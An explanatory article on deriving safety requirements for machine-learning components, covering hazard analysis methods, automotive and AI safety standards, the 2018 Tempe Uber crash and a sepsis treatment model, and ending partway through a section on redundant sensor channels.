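# Safety requirements for machine-learning components, and how they differ from accuracy and robustness targets

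## Why a model error is not yet a hazard

A safety requirement for a machine-learning component states how well the component must work for the larger system to be acceptably safe. The component might be a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, or one that marks suspicious tissue in a patient's scan. Machine-learning engineers usually set targets for accuracy (how often the output is right) and robustness (how little the output changes when something disturbs the input). Safety engineers start from the injury they want to prevent and work back through the system to the network. Their targets can be quite different, so a network that meets one set can fail the other.

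### A car approaching a crossing

A self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h as a woman steps off the kerb. Harm means injury to people, or serious damage to property or the environment; here it would be the car hitting her. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. In this case, the hazard is that the car is travelling at speed towards a person it has not detected. Harm is not certain, since she may jump back. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in software products, gives a similar example of a delivery robot on a pavement and describes a hazard as necessary but not sufficient for an accident.

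The ML model in this car is the trained function, which takes an image and returns boxes with labels such as "pedestrian". The ML component is the model together with the software around it, such as the code that resizes each image and discards doubtful boxes. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sketches a typical layout for the parts that come after the component. The boxes go into a database of tracked objects, along with data from other sensors, and a decision component uses the database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering.

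Suppose the model misses the woman in one image. If the camera delivers 30 images a second, the car moves less than half a metre before the next one arrives. The tracker still holds her position from the previous image, so the later parts of the system absorb the error and the car brakes as it should. Now suppose the model misses her in every image for two seconds because her dark coat blends into a wet road at dusk. The car covers about 28 metres without braking, and that is a hazard. Propagation is the passage of a model error through later parts of the system until it causes a hazard or something absorbs it. It depends on many things besides the model, including the car's speed. The same two-second miss would matter far less in a queue of traffic at walking pace.

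The car has to handle dusk and a wet road only if its operational design domain (ODD) includes them. The ODD is the stated set of conditions (roads, weather, light, speeds, users) in which the system has to work. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. Narrowing the ODD is a legitimate way to make a system safer, but the car then has to detect when it has left its ODD. If a learned model does the detecting, that model will make errors too, as the report points out.

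No system is free of risk. The committee defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe if its risk is below the level society tolerates. Commercial jets, for example, had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The tolerable level is a social choice that depends on context, and would be different for the same aircraft in military service.

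### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the absence of defects in a system or part, and engineers often express it as the mean time between failures. They can measure a brake pump's reliability on a test bench, without a car. Safety depends on the system around the part. A pedestrian detector that misses one person in twenty is harmless in a photo-sorting app, but the same model could be lethal in a car with no other sensor. *Safety* therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system and argues that analysing a model alone cannot assure it.

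The textbook illustrates the difference with a tank of flammable gas, an example borrowed from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A relief valve prevents this by releasing gas when the pressure gets too high, even if the walls are thinner and less reliable. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, writes a little more cautiously that raising the ratio of burst pressure to working pressure often brings new dangers of explosion or chemical reaction if the tank ruptures.

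The tank analogy fits machine learning fairly well. Raising a detector's score is like thickening the tank's walls. Misses become rarer, but each one does as much damage as before, or more if the builder lets the car drive faster because of the better score. The valve corresponds to any measure that keeps a miss from causing a collision. For the car at the crossing, that could be a radar that triggers the brakes on its own, or a map that makes the car slow down before every crossing, whether or not the model detects anyone. With such measures, the system can be safe even if the model is unreliable.

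Safety mechanisms help only to the extent that they do not fail together with the model, and none could make up for a detector that missed half of all pedestrians. Accuracy therefore still matters, but the textbook warns against relying on it alone, because it considers it unlikely that anyone will make models so reliable that their mistakes stop mattering. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but the National Academies reach the same conclusion about perception for three reasons: distant objects and bad weather make the image itself ambiguous, training data has gaps and wrong labels, and learning methods tend to favour common cases over rare ones.

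Accidents also happen when nothing has failed. Leveson describes one at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as required. It happened to have just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve lifted and discharged the contents into the atmosphere.

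Every component in that plant worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Even the relief valve worked, and the chemicals escaped through it. Leveson's remedy is to change the design so that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve. A learned model can contribute to the same kind of accident. Suppose a detector meets its specification of finding pedestrians within 40 metres, the brakes meet theirs, and the planner sets a speed from which the car needs 50 metres to stop. Testing the detector against its own specification will not reveal the problem.

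Reliability targets can be useful for safety, and commercial aviation relies on them heavily. Aircraft builders identify hazards, trace them to components and give each component a reliability target, so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's failure rate. Leveson credits part of this approach's success to the slow pace of change in aircraft design, which gives the industry time to learn from past accidents. She notes that accident rates rose on aircraft with new technology such as computerised cockpits. A road vehicle built around a new kind of learned perception has much less accident history to learn from.

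### Counting a detector's errors

A detector can miss something that is there, such as a pedestrian (a false negative), or detect something that is not, such as a pedestrian where there is only a litter bin (a false positive). False positives can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for a litter bin may be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues, whose worked example is a stop-sign detector, set a limit on false detections for this reason, and add that an unpredictable car can provoke other drivers to overtake suddenly.

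Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real. A detector gives every box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold its developers choose. The table below shows invented counts for the same model at a high and a low threshold, on a test set with 200 real pedestrians.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
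|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 180 | 194 |
| Pedestrians missed (false negatives) | 20 | 6 |
| Reports of nobody (false positives) | 10 | 60 |
| Recall | 180 of 200 = 90% | 194 of 200 = 97% |
| Precision | 180 of 190 = 95% | 194 of 254 = 76% |

Lowering the threshold cuts the misses from 20 to 6 but multiplies the false alarms by six. Which threshold is safer depends on how the car uses the detections and where it drives. The lower one looks attractive if a second sensor can veto false alarms, but may not be if every detection triggers the brakes on a fast road. Hospitals face the same trade-off between missed disease and needless alarms when a model reads scans.

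Researchers who compare detectors usually want one number that does not depend on a threshold, and the standard one is mean average precision (mAP). For each object class, they lower the threshold step by step, record precision at each level of recall, and average it. They then take the mean over all classes. A box counts as a correct detection only if it overlaps sufficiently with the box a human annotator drew. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. mAP therefore combines recall, precision and how well the model places its boxes. It is useful for ranking models, but an average can hide the few misses that would hurt somebody.

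### Two meanings of robustness

In machine learning, a model is robust if its output or accuracy changes little when its input changes in some defined way. *Safety* gives the example of a model that lacks robustness because it recognises a stop sign only until the image is slightly rotated, fog comes in, or the sensor ages. Any claim of robustness needs to specify which input changes it covers, since robustness to small random noise is no evidence of robustness to fog.

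In safety engineering, robustness is a component's ability to keep meeting its safety requirement across its ODD and under foreseeable faults, such as a dirty lens. A model that returned "no pedestrian" for every image would be perfectly robust in the machine-learning sense, because no disturbance could change its output, but it would miss every pedestrian. Conversely, a component can meet its requirement even when its model's boxes flicker from one image to the next, because the component's software smooths out the flicker.

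Safety documents do not always distinguish robustness from safety. Paterson and colleagues' robustness requirement for their stop-sign detector is that it maintain the required performance despite rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, which is close to the safety sense. Much of the research literature instead tests models against tiny, deliberately chosen changes to pixels. A supplier who offers evidence of robustness may mean either, so it is worth asking which.

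### The standards and guides

Four documents shape most of this work for road vehicles. Three come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization.

ISO 26262 is the oldest of them and deals with faults such as a broken wire, a corrupted memory cell or a bug in the code. It covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it analyse hazards for the whole vehicle, derive safety goals from them, and control the faults that could violate those goals. The 2018 edition is still the latest published, but a revision is under way. The comment period on a working draft of the revision's vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, closed on 3 March 2026.

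The case of the woman in the dark coat falls outside that scheme because nothing in the car was broken. It falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that arise when a system has no faults but its specification or performance is not good enough. The standard names machine learning as an area where this is particularly relevant. Under ISO 21448, engineers have to establish that the intended function is safe, which ISO 26262 assumes. A project with a learned detector normally needs ISO 26262 for the chip that runs the model and ISO 21448 for what the model fails to detect. On 3 July 2026, ISO began work on a new draft of ISO 21448 too.

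ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adapts and extends both standards for AI. It sets out a method for deriving safety requirements for AI systems and gives guidance on data, testing and monitoring in use. It leaves hazard analysis at the vehicle level, as the older standards do. It states that AI applications are too varied for one set of detailed requirements, so it does not specify, for example, the recall a pedestrian detector needs. Instead, it concentrates on helping each project build its own safety argument.

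The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard, and ISO has started on a replacement. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* entered ISO's work programme on 7 October 2026 and will define the vocabulary for a series of full standards. ISO has also registered a second part, with general requirements and a safety life cycle.

The fourth document is a method from the University of York called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Its product is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS builds the portion of that argument which concerns the ML component, in six stages:

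1. fixing the scope and the component's share of the safety requirements
2. turning that share into requirements on the model
3. managing the data
4. training the model
5. verifying it
6. deploying it in the system

The method assumes that somebody has already identified the right system safety requirements, so a mistake in those requirements passes through all six stages undetected. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the six stages to models that learn by trial and error.

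Aviation has no finished equivalent yet. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly drafting one, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025 they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the working group's schedule now gives a target date of 31 December 2026 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes risks and methods for industry in general. A follow-up with actual requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Comments on its collection of worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

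### From a hazard to a tested model

These documents differ in vocabulary and in how much they prescribe, but the work they describe runs in roughly the same order. In practice engineers go round it more than once, because a failed test often sends them back to the requirement or to the data. For the car at the crossing the steps are these:

1. Find the model errors that can lead to harm. A missed person in the car's path can; a missed person on a distant pavement usually cannot.
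2. Divide the safety target between the model and the rest of the system, including the tracker, any second sensor, the brakes and the speed at which the car may approach.
3. Take the component's share, its allocated safety requirement, and restate it as something measurable on a model, such as recall for pedestrians within a stated distance. The result is an ML safety requirement.
4. Compute which errors the rest of the system can tolerate, for example how many images in a row the model may miss somebody before the car can no longer stop.
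5. Write down the conditions under which the requirement has to hold: dusk, rain, a dirty lens.
6. Choose measures that get worse when the danger to the pedestrian gets worse.
7. Gather data and test. In open-loop tests engineers score the model's outputs against recorded images; in closed-loop tests they run the model inside a simulated or real car, where a missed pedestrian changes what the car does next.

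## Finding which model errors can lead to harm

Hazard analysis traces how a detector's mistakes could injure people. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, describes it as "investigating an accident before it happens". Unlike a crash investigator, who can examine wreckage, the analyst has only a model of the design and some idea of how accidents happen, which may exist only in the analyst's head.

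A learned model makes this harder because nobody can predict its mistakes from its design. Analysts can still list the ways an output might be wrong and trace how each error would affect the rest of the car.

### Listing the hazards

The analysts first decide what counts as the system. For the car at the crossing, it is the camera, detector, tracker, planner and brakes, plus the safety driver if there is one. If they leave the driver out, they cannot assess whether the driver will be watching the road.

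Next they define the ODD, including its assumptions about people. For example, they decide whether the car has to cope with someone who crosses fifty metres from the nearest crossing. If it doesn't, the car should not drive on roads where people do that.

Then they list the hazards as states of the whole car, such as travelling at speed towards a person it has not registered, braking hard with another vehicle close behind, or standing still in a live traffic lane. "The detector misses a pedestrian" does not go on this list because it is an error in one component. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook, also distinguishes wrong predictions from system failures.

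Analysts can usually draw hazards from accident reports on similar systems and from some safety standards, and *Safety* recommends using both. It also describes ranking the hazards by risk, for which rough categories such as "unlikely" and "severe" are normally enough.

### Working backward with a fault tree

A fault tree starts with the unwanted event at the top. The analyst asks what could cause it, then asks what could cause each of those causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

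*Planning for Mistakes* works through a driverless train that closes its door on a passenger. A camera with a learned model watches the door, and a pressure sensor in the door provides a second check. Written out, the tree is:

- passenger trapped = person in door AND (both checks fail OR an operator has overridden them)
- both checks fail = camera check fails AND pressure check fails
- camera check fails = wrong prediction OR broken camera OR bad light
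- pressure check fails = broken sensor OR crashed sensor software

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that is just sufficient to cause the top event. When somebody is in the door, the camera check can fail in three ways and the pressure check in two, which gives six minimal cut sets. The override makes a seventh, the only one that involves a single fault.

The tree also shows the effect of a design change. If the door stays open whenever the sensor software stops responding, a software crash can no longer contribute to the accident, and the number of cut sets falls from seven to four. More often, designers cannot remove an event, so they add another that must also occur for the accident to happen, such as the failure of a second pressure sensor.

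The textbook recommends leaving "wrong prediction" as a basic event, with nothing below it, because engineers can rarely say exactly why a model failed. This is sensible, but it leaves the tree with no information about when the model will fail.

### Working forward from each error

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction. The analyst lists the components and the ways each can fail, then traces what would follow from each failure. The analyst records the results in a table with one row per failure mode, giving its effects, possible causes, how to detect it, and what to do about it.

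Thinking of the failure modes is the hard part. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps by supplying guidewords, such as NO, MORE, LESS, PART OF, OTHER THAN and LATE, which the analyst applies to each output. Some combinations make no sense, but others identify possible failures. For a pedestrian detector, NO means a missed person, PART OF means a box around only the legs, and OTHER THAN means a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist. Some researchers have proposed extra guidewords for machine learning, including PERTURBED and INCOMPLETE. Analysts can also apply all the guidewords to training data and labels.

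The table below is an invented example. It follows five detector errors in a town street and on a motorway.

| Detector error | Town street at 50 km/h, woman stepping off the kerb | Motorway at 110 km/h, lorry close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: no box for a real person | The car does not brake and may hit her | People are rarely there, but a driver who has left a broken-down car would probably die |
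| Invented: a box where there is nobody | A needless stop, with some risk of a bump from behind | Hard braking in front of the lorry, possibly a fatal crash |
| Misplaced: a box one or two metres off | She appears to be still on the pavement, so the car keeps its speed | A worker on the hard shoulder appears to be in the lane, so the car brakes or swerves |
| Late: a box half a second after she comes into view | The car covers 7 metres before it can react | The car covers 15 metres before it can react |
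| Flickering: a box that comes and goes | The tracker can bridge short gaps, but may lose her speed and direction | A false box that comes and goes makes the car brake in jerks, which the lorry driver cannot anticipate |

Detecting a pedestrian who isn't there is mostly a nuisance in town but may be the worst error on the motorway. A requirement that limits all "errors" together, or sets one false-alarm rate for the whole ODD, ignores this difference. Studying the detector alone is not enough to complete the flickering row, because the effect of flickering depends on what the tracker does when a box disappears or changes its label.

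Analysts can also apply FMEA to the steps of building a model, such as collecting and labelling the data. ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety and AI lists FMEA "at the process level", but *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, found that the report gives little guidance. Torc published its own version of FMEA for machine learning.

### Looking for unsafe commands

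System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with colleagues, starts from how a system is controlled, whereas FMEA and HAZOP start from something going wrong in a part. The analyst draws the system as layers of controllers, each sending commands to the process below it and receiving feedback from it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the next two steps, in which the analyst lists the unsafe control actions and then writes loss scenarios that trace how each one could happen.

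In the car, the planner is a controller, braking is one of its commands, and the list of tracked objects is part of its feedback. The analyst asks when braking or not braking would be dangerous. The planner might fail to brake for the woman, brake hard when nobody is ahead and a lorry is behind, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. A wrong detection could cause any of these, but so could a correct detection that reaches the planner too late, or a tracker that reports her as standing still when she is walking.

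Asking questions such as "when would braking come too late?" also catches problems in which no part fails, such as the earlier mismatch between a detector specified for 40 metres and a car that needs 50 metres to stop. An FMEA that looks only for departures from specification would miss this mismatch.

Engineers can turn a hazard into a constraint on the system by requiring that it not occur. If the hazard is that the car drives at speed towards a person it has not detected, the constraint is that the car must not do so. Engineers can then refine this into a rule the planner can enforce: the car must never drive too fast to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects people.

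### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

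The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 107 metres. It was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and, by simple arithmetic, could have stopped in a little over 40 metres, even within the limits Uber had set on its braking. A score based only on whether the car detected an object would therefore have counted this as a success.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
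|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
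| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

To predict a path, the software combined an object's past positions with a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated her as a new object. With no history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up a little history, the software used the goal for vehicles or bicycles and predicted that she would move straight along the left lane. In both cases, it failed to predict that she would walk across the road.

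A correct label alone would not have been enough for the software to predict that the woman would cross, because it did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled the woman as one.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the danger and gave the human operator time to take over, but it didn't warn the operator when the second began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. After the delay, the software was designed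 to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow down gently. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

The delay probably contributed less to the harm than the discarded history did, although it has become the best-known detail of the crash. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to the 7 m/s² limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed by a few miles an hour. The car had already travelled about 85 metres in 4.4 seconds without predicting that she would cross its path.

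The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But two other barriers were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because its radars could interfere with Uber's and the brake unit could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with that braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

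The operator was the other barrier. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the crash as an example of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a failure of the larger system. It argues that people make poor backups for automation because their attention fades when they are not in control. The two accounts partly agree. NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act, but it also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation and faulted Uber for doing too little about it. A hazard analysis that includes the operator would treat "not watching" as an expected failure mode.

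People at Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them, and operators said they met such pedestrians routinely. The test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. But Uber never turned this knowledge into a requirement for the path prediction software.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, no longer had the one-second delay, and could brake hard even when this would only soften a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. It also labelled the woman correctly, at 88 metres, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from better perception and how much from better handling of perception errors.

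### The AI Clinician

In a hospital the hazards are less obvious, because doctors may disagree about the right treatment. The AI Clinician is a research system for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on records of past patients, with a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and a penalty if not.

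Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to this system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Sepsis treatment has no agreed gold standard, so they looked for decisions that are plainly dangerous. They worked out when too little or too much of each of the two drugs would do harm, with help from clinicians and the literature. This is close to applying HAZOP's guide words LESS and MORE to each output. They then used a public database of intensive care records, with 984,269 decision points, to count how often doctors had made such decisions.

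| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Times the condition arose | Share in which doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | High blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

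In three of the four scenarios, the original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than the doctors did. The difference was not statistically significant for withholding fluid from patients with low blood pressure and low venous pressure. Because no clear line separates low blood pressure from normal, the team repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs.

They then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for every decision that matched one of the four scenarios, a figure they reached by trial and error. By the paper's count, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929. This is a reduction of 12% compared with the doctors. (The paper's own figures for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, so the percentages are approximate.)

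The estimated value of the model's treatment policy fell from 99.5 to 90 on the study's scale, where the doctors' policy scored about 0. Festor and colleagues conclude that safety improved without much loss of performance. Some fall was to be expected, since the new score subtracts penalties that the old one did not. But both values were estimated from old records, and no patient received treatment on the model's advice.

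Despite the 12% reduction, the retrained model still recommended a hazardous decision, as defined by its developers, at 1.9% of all decision points. A training penalty makes the model less likely to recommend such decisions but does not prevent it from doing so. If the four scenarios are unacceptable, a simple check outside the model could block them.

The study's other difficulty is that the decisions labelled unsafe may not always be unacceptable. It is hard to believe that intensive care doctors endangered more than half of their patients with low blood pressure. In the study, these decisions were more common in patients who were otherwise fairly well, for whom a doctor might reasonably wait. Some patients were probably near the end of life, despite the team's efforts to exclude them, and others, such as those with certain brain haemorrhages, may have needed high blood pressure. The comparison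 between the model and doctors therefore shows how often their decisions matched the definition of a hazard, not how often they harmed someone.

Advice harms a patient only if someone acts on it. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026) argues that assurance methods centred on the AI function, including AMLAS, do not fully address how clinicians and AI work together. It cites studies that applied HAZOP to the whole clinical system and derived safety requirements from the analysis.

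### The dispute over component analysis

Some safety specialists think FMEA and fault trees are the wrong tools for AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes this case most directly. The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper on 7 March 2023, so its remarks on current practice describe the time of GPT-3 and Bard. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026.

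Hardware parts fail at random, through wear or radiation for example, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails because of flaws in its design, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. Measuring random failures does not reveal these flaws, and only changing the design removes them. The problem is worse with learned models, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can also miss behaviour that arises only when parts interact, because it examines parts one at a time.

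*Planning for Mistakes* describes an obstacle detector on a train that is right 99.99% of the time on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. An engineer who enters the detector's failure probability as 0.0001 in a fault tree, and multiplies it by the failure rate of a second sensor, gets a figure that may be right for passengers on average. For a passenger in a wheelchair, the detector's failure probability should be close to 1. Adding a second copy of the model would not help, since it would miss the same people.

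Kroll and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from past disasters. The AUC in their title is the "area under the curve", a common score of classifier performance, and they argue that no value of it makes a system safe. They recall that Boeing, when adding a subsystem to the 737 MAX-8, pointed regulators to its good record on a military tanker. But the two installations differed in important ways, so the evidence from the tanker did not hold for the 737 MAX-8. Nobody explained the differences to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

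The same textbook that warns against treating model errors as random still considers FMEA a natural fit for machine learning, because analysts can assume the model will sometimes be wrong and use FMEA to think through the consequences. Used this way, FMEA needs no failure rate. *Safety* suggests alternating between FMEA and fault trees, using an FMEA to find a hazard that a wrong prediction could cause, then a fault tree to look for other ways to reach the same hazard. Khlaaf would also keep FMEA, but within a broader framework such as MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, with STPA or a safety case to deal with interactions.

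Both sides reject made-up failure probabilities for models, and both reject an analysis that stops at a table of component failures. They disagree mainly about how useful such a table is.

The Tempe crash suggests that listing model errors in a table has some value. A row for "label changes from moment to moment" would have prompted an analyst to ask what the software did with a relabelled object, and so to discover that it discarded the object's history. It is harder to see how separate rows would have revealed the combination of delayed braking, no warning to the operator, a single operator expected to catch everything, and Volvo's braking switched off. An analyst could find that combination more directly by asking when late braking would be dangerous. These judgments are easier to make in hindsight.

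There is little direct evidence that one method finds more hazards than another. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but this finding doesn't show how STPA compares with FMEA. Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP, the accident model on which STPA is based, but question whether it applies to systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a written specification. They also worry that people will assume a system is safe because its analysis is complete. None of these methods can guarantee a complete list of hazards, and the textbook acknowledges this about its own method.

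### Models with no defined use

Hazard analysis begins with a system and an operational design domain (ODD), and a general-purpose language model has neither until someone puts it to a specific use. One customer may use it to summarise patients' notes and another to write code for a water pump. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy can kill a patient, but that hazard does not arise in the pump code. A list of hazards drawn up for the model alone therefore could not cover every use.

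Khlaaf calls the problem "intractable" in this form and proposes to avoid it by assessing each intended use separately. Aviation regulators do this when they certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements; they have no general test for "vehicles". Khlaaf also extends the ODD to AI systems outside transport. The extended ODD would describe the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm or attack can reach or leave the system, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data. Analysts would go through these headings to find hazards and rank each by its probability times its severity. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the probability.

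Khlaaf also objects to the idea that a model is safe if it does what its makers or users intend, which is roughly what AI developers mean by alignment. In safety engineering, intended behaviour is itself a possible source of harm. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s².

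Whoever deploys the model does most of the work of assessing each use. The hospital knows what an omitted allergy would do, but it usually knows little about how the developer trained the model or what changed in the latest version. The developer knows both, but usually knows little about how an omission would affect the hospital's patients.

Developers can still analyse hazards that do not depend on a particular use if they treat their own organisation and its safeguards as the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives the example of a model whose actual capabilities exceed those its safeguards were built for. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. If they fall short, the developer must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do, which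 amounts to imposing an ODD after the fact.

Structured analysis of this kind was not yet common in 2025. Mylius noted that all the leading AI companies had published safety frameworks with capability thresholds and planned mitigations, but that none described in detail a structured way to identify hazards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found a related weakness in proposed safety cases for general-purpose models, which tend to justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. The safety case for an aircraft engine rests mainly on recorded design decisions that engineers made to control known hazards, although they also test whether the engine survives a bird strike. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start listing hazards before training and to maintain the list until they retire the model.

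## Dividing the safety target between the model and the rest of the system

Hazard analysis produces a list of things the car should do only very rarely. Someone then has to set a maximum rate for them and decide how much each part of the car should contribute to meeting it.

### From one target to several budgets

The division starts with a safety target for the whole car. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) take the 2019 death rate on German roads, about one per 250 million kilometres driven, and assume people will want automated cars to be at least ten times safer, and perhaps a hundred times. Brake and planner failures can also cause deaths, so they give perception between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk. Perception errors may then cause at most one death per 5 billion kilometres under the most lenient of these figures,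 and one per 250 billion under the strictest. Gottschalk and colleagues call these factors ad hoc and ask for public debate about them.

People who build detectors measure failures per encounter rather than per kilometre. Suppose a car encounters a person in its path once every 1,000 km, and one in five of the people it fails to detect in time dies. A target of one death in 5 billion kilometres then allows one failure in a million encounters. The detector, the tracker and any other sensors have to meet that figure together.

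Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, does the same for stop signs in a worked example for the British standards body BSI. The vehicle's safety analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car is expected to encounter over that distance gives the permitted probability of missing a given sign.

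This budget is valid only for the operational design domain (ODD) it was calculated for. If people step into the car's path five times as often in a city centre as in the original ODD, meeting the same safety target means reducing the allowed failure rate from one in a million encounters to one in five million.

### Improving the model or tolerating its errors

Engineers can meet a safety target by making the model miss fewer people or by making its misses less dangerous. The National Academies suggest plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy grows with the amount of training data. Designers then pick an accuracy target by weighing the cost of more data against the cost and complexity of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

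Each addition of training data usually reduces a model's misses by less than the one before. If misses halve each time the data quadruples, going from one miss in ten encounters to one in twenty takes four times the data, which may be worth the cost. Going from one in 1,000 to one in a million takes a million times the data. At some point, adding a radar costs less than collecting more data.

But a radar helps only to the extent that it does not miss the same people as the camera.

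### A second channel

A channel here means a sensor with its own processing that can detect a pedestrian without help. Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either channel detects one. If their misses are independent, both channels miss the pedestrian in 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of encounters, or one in a million, which equals the budget worked out above.

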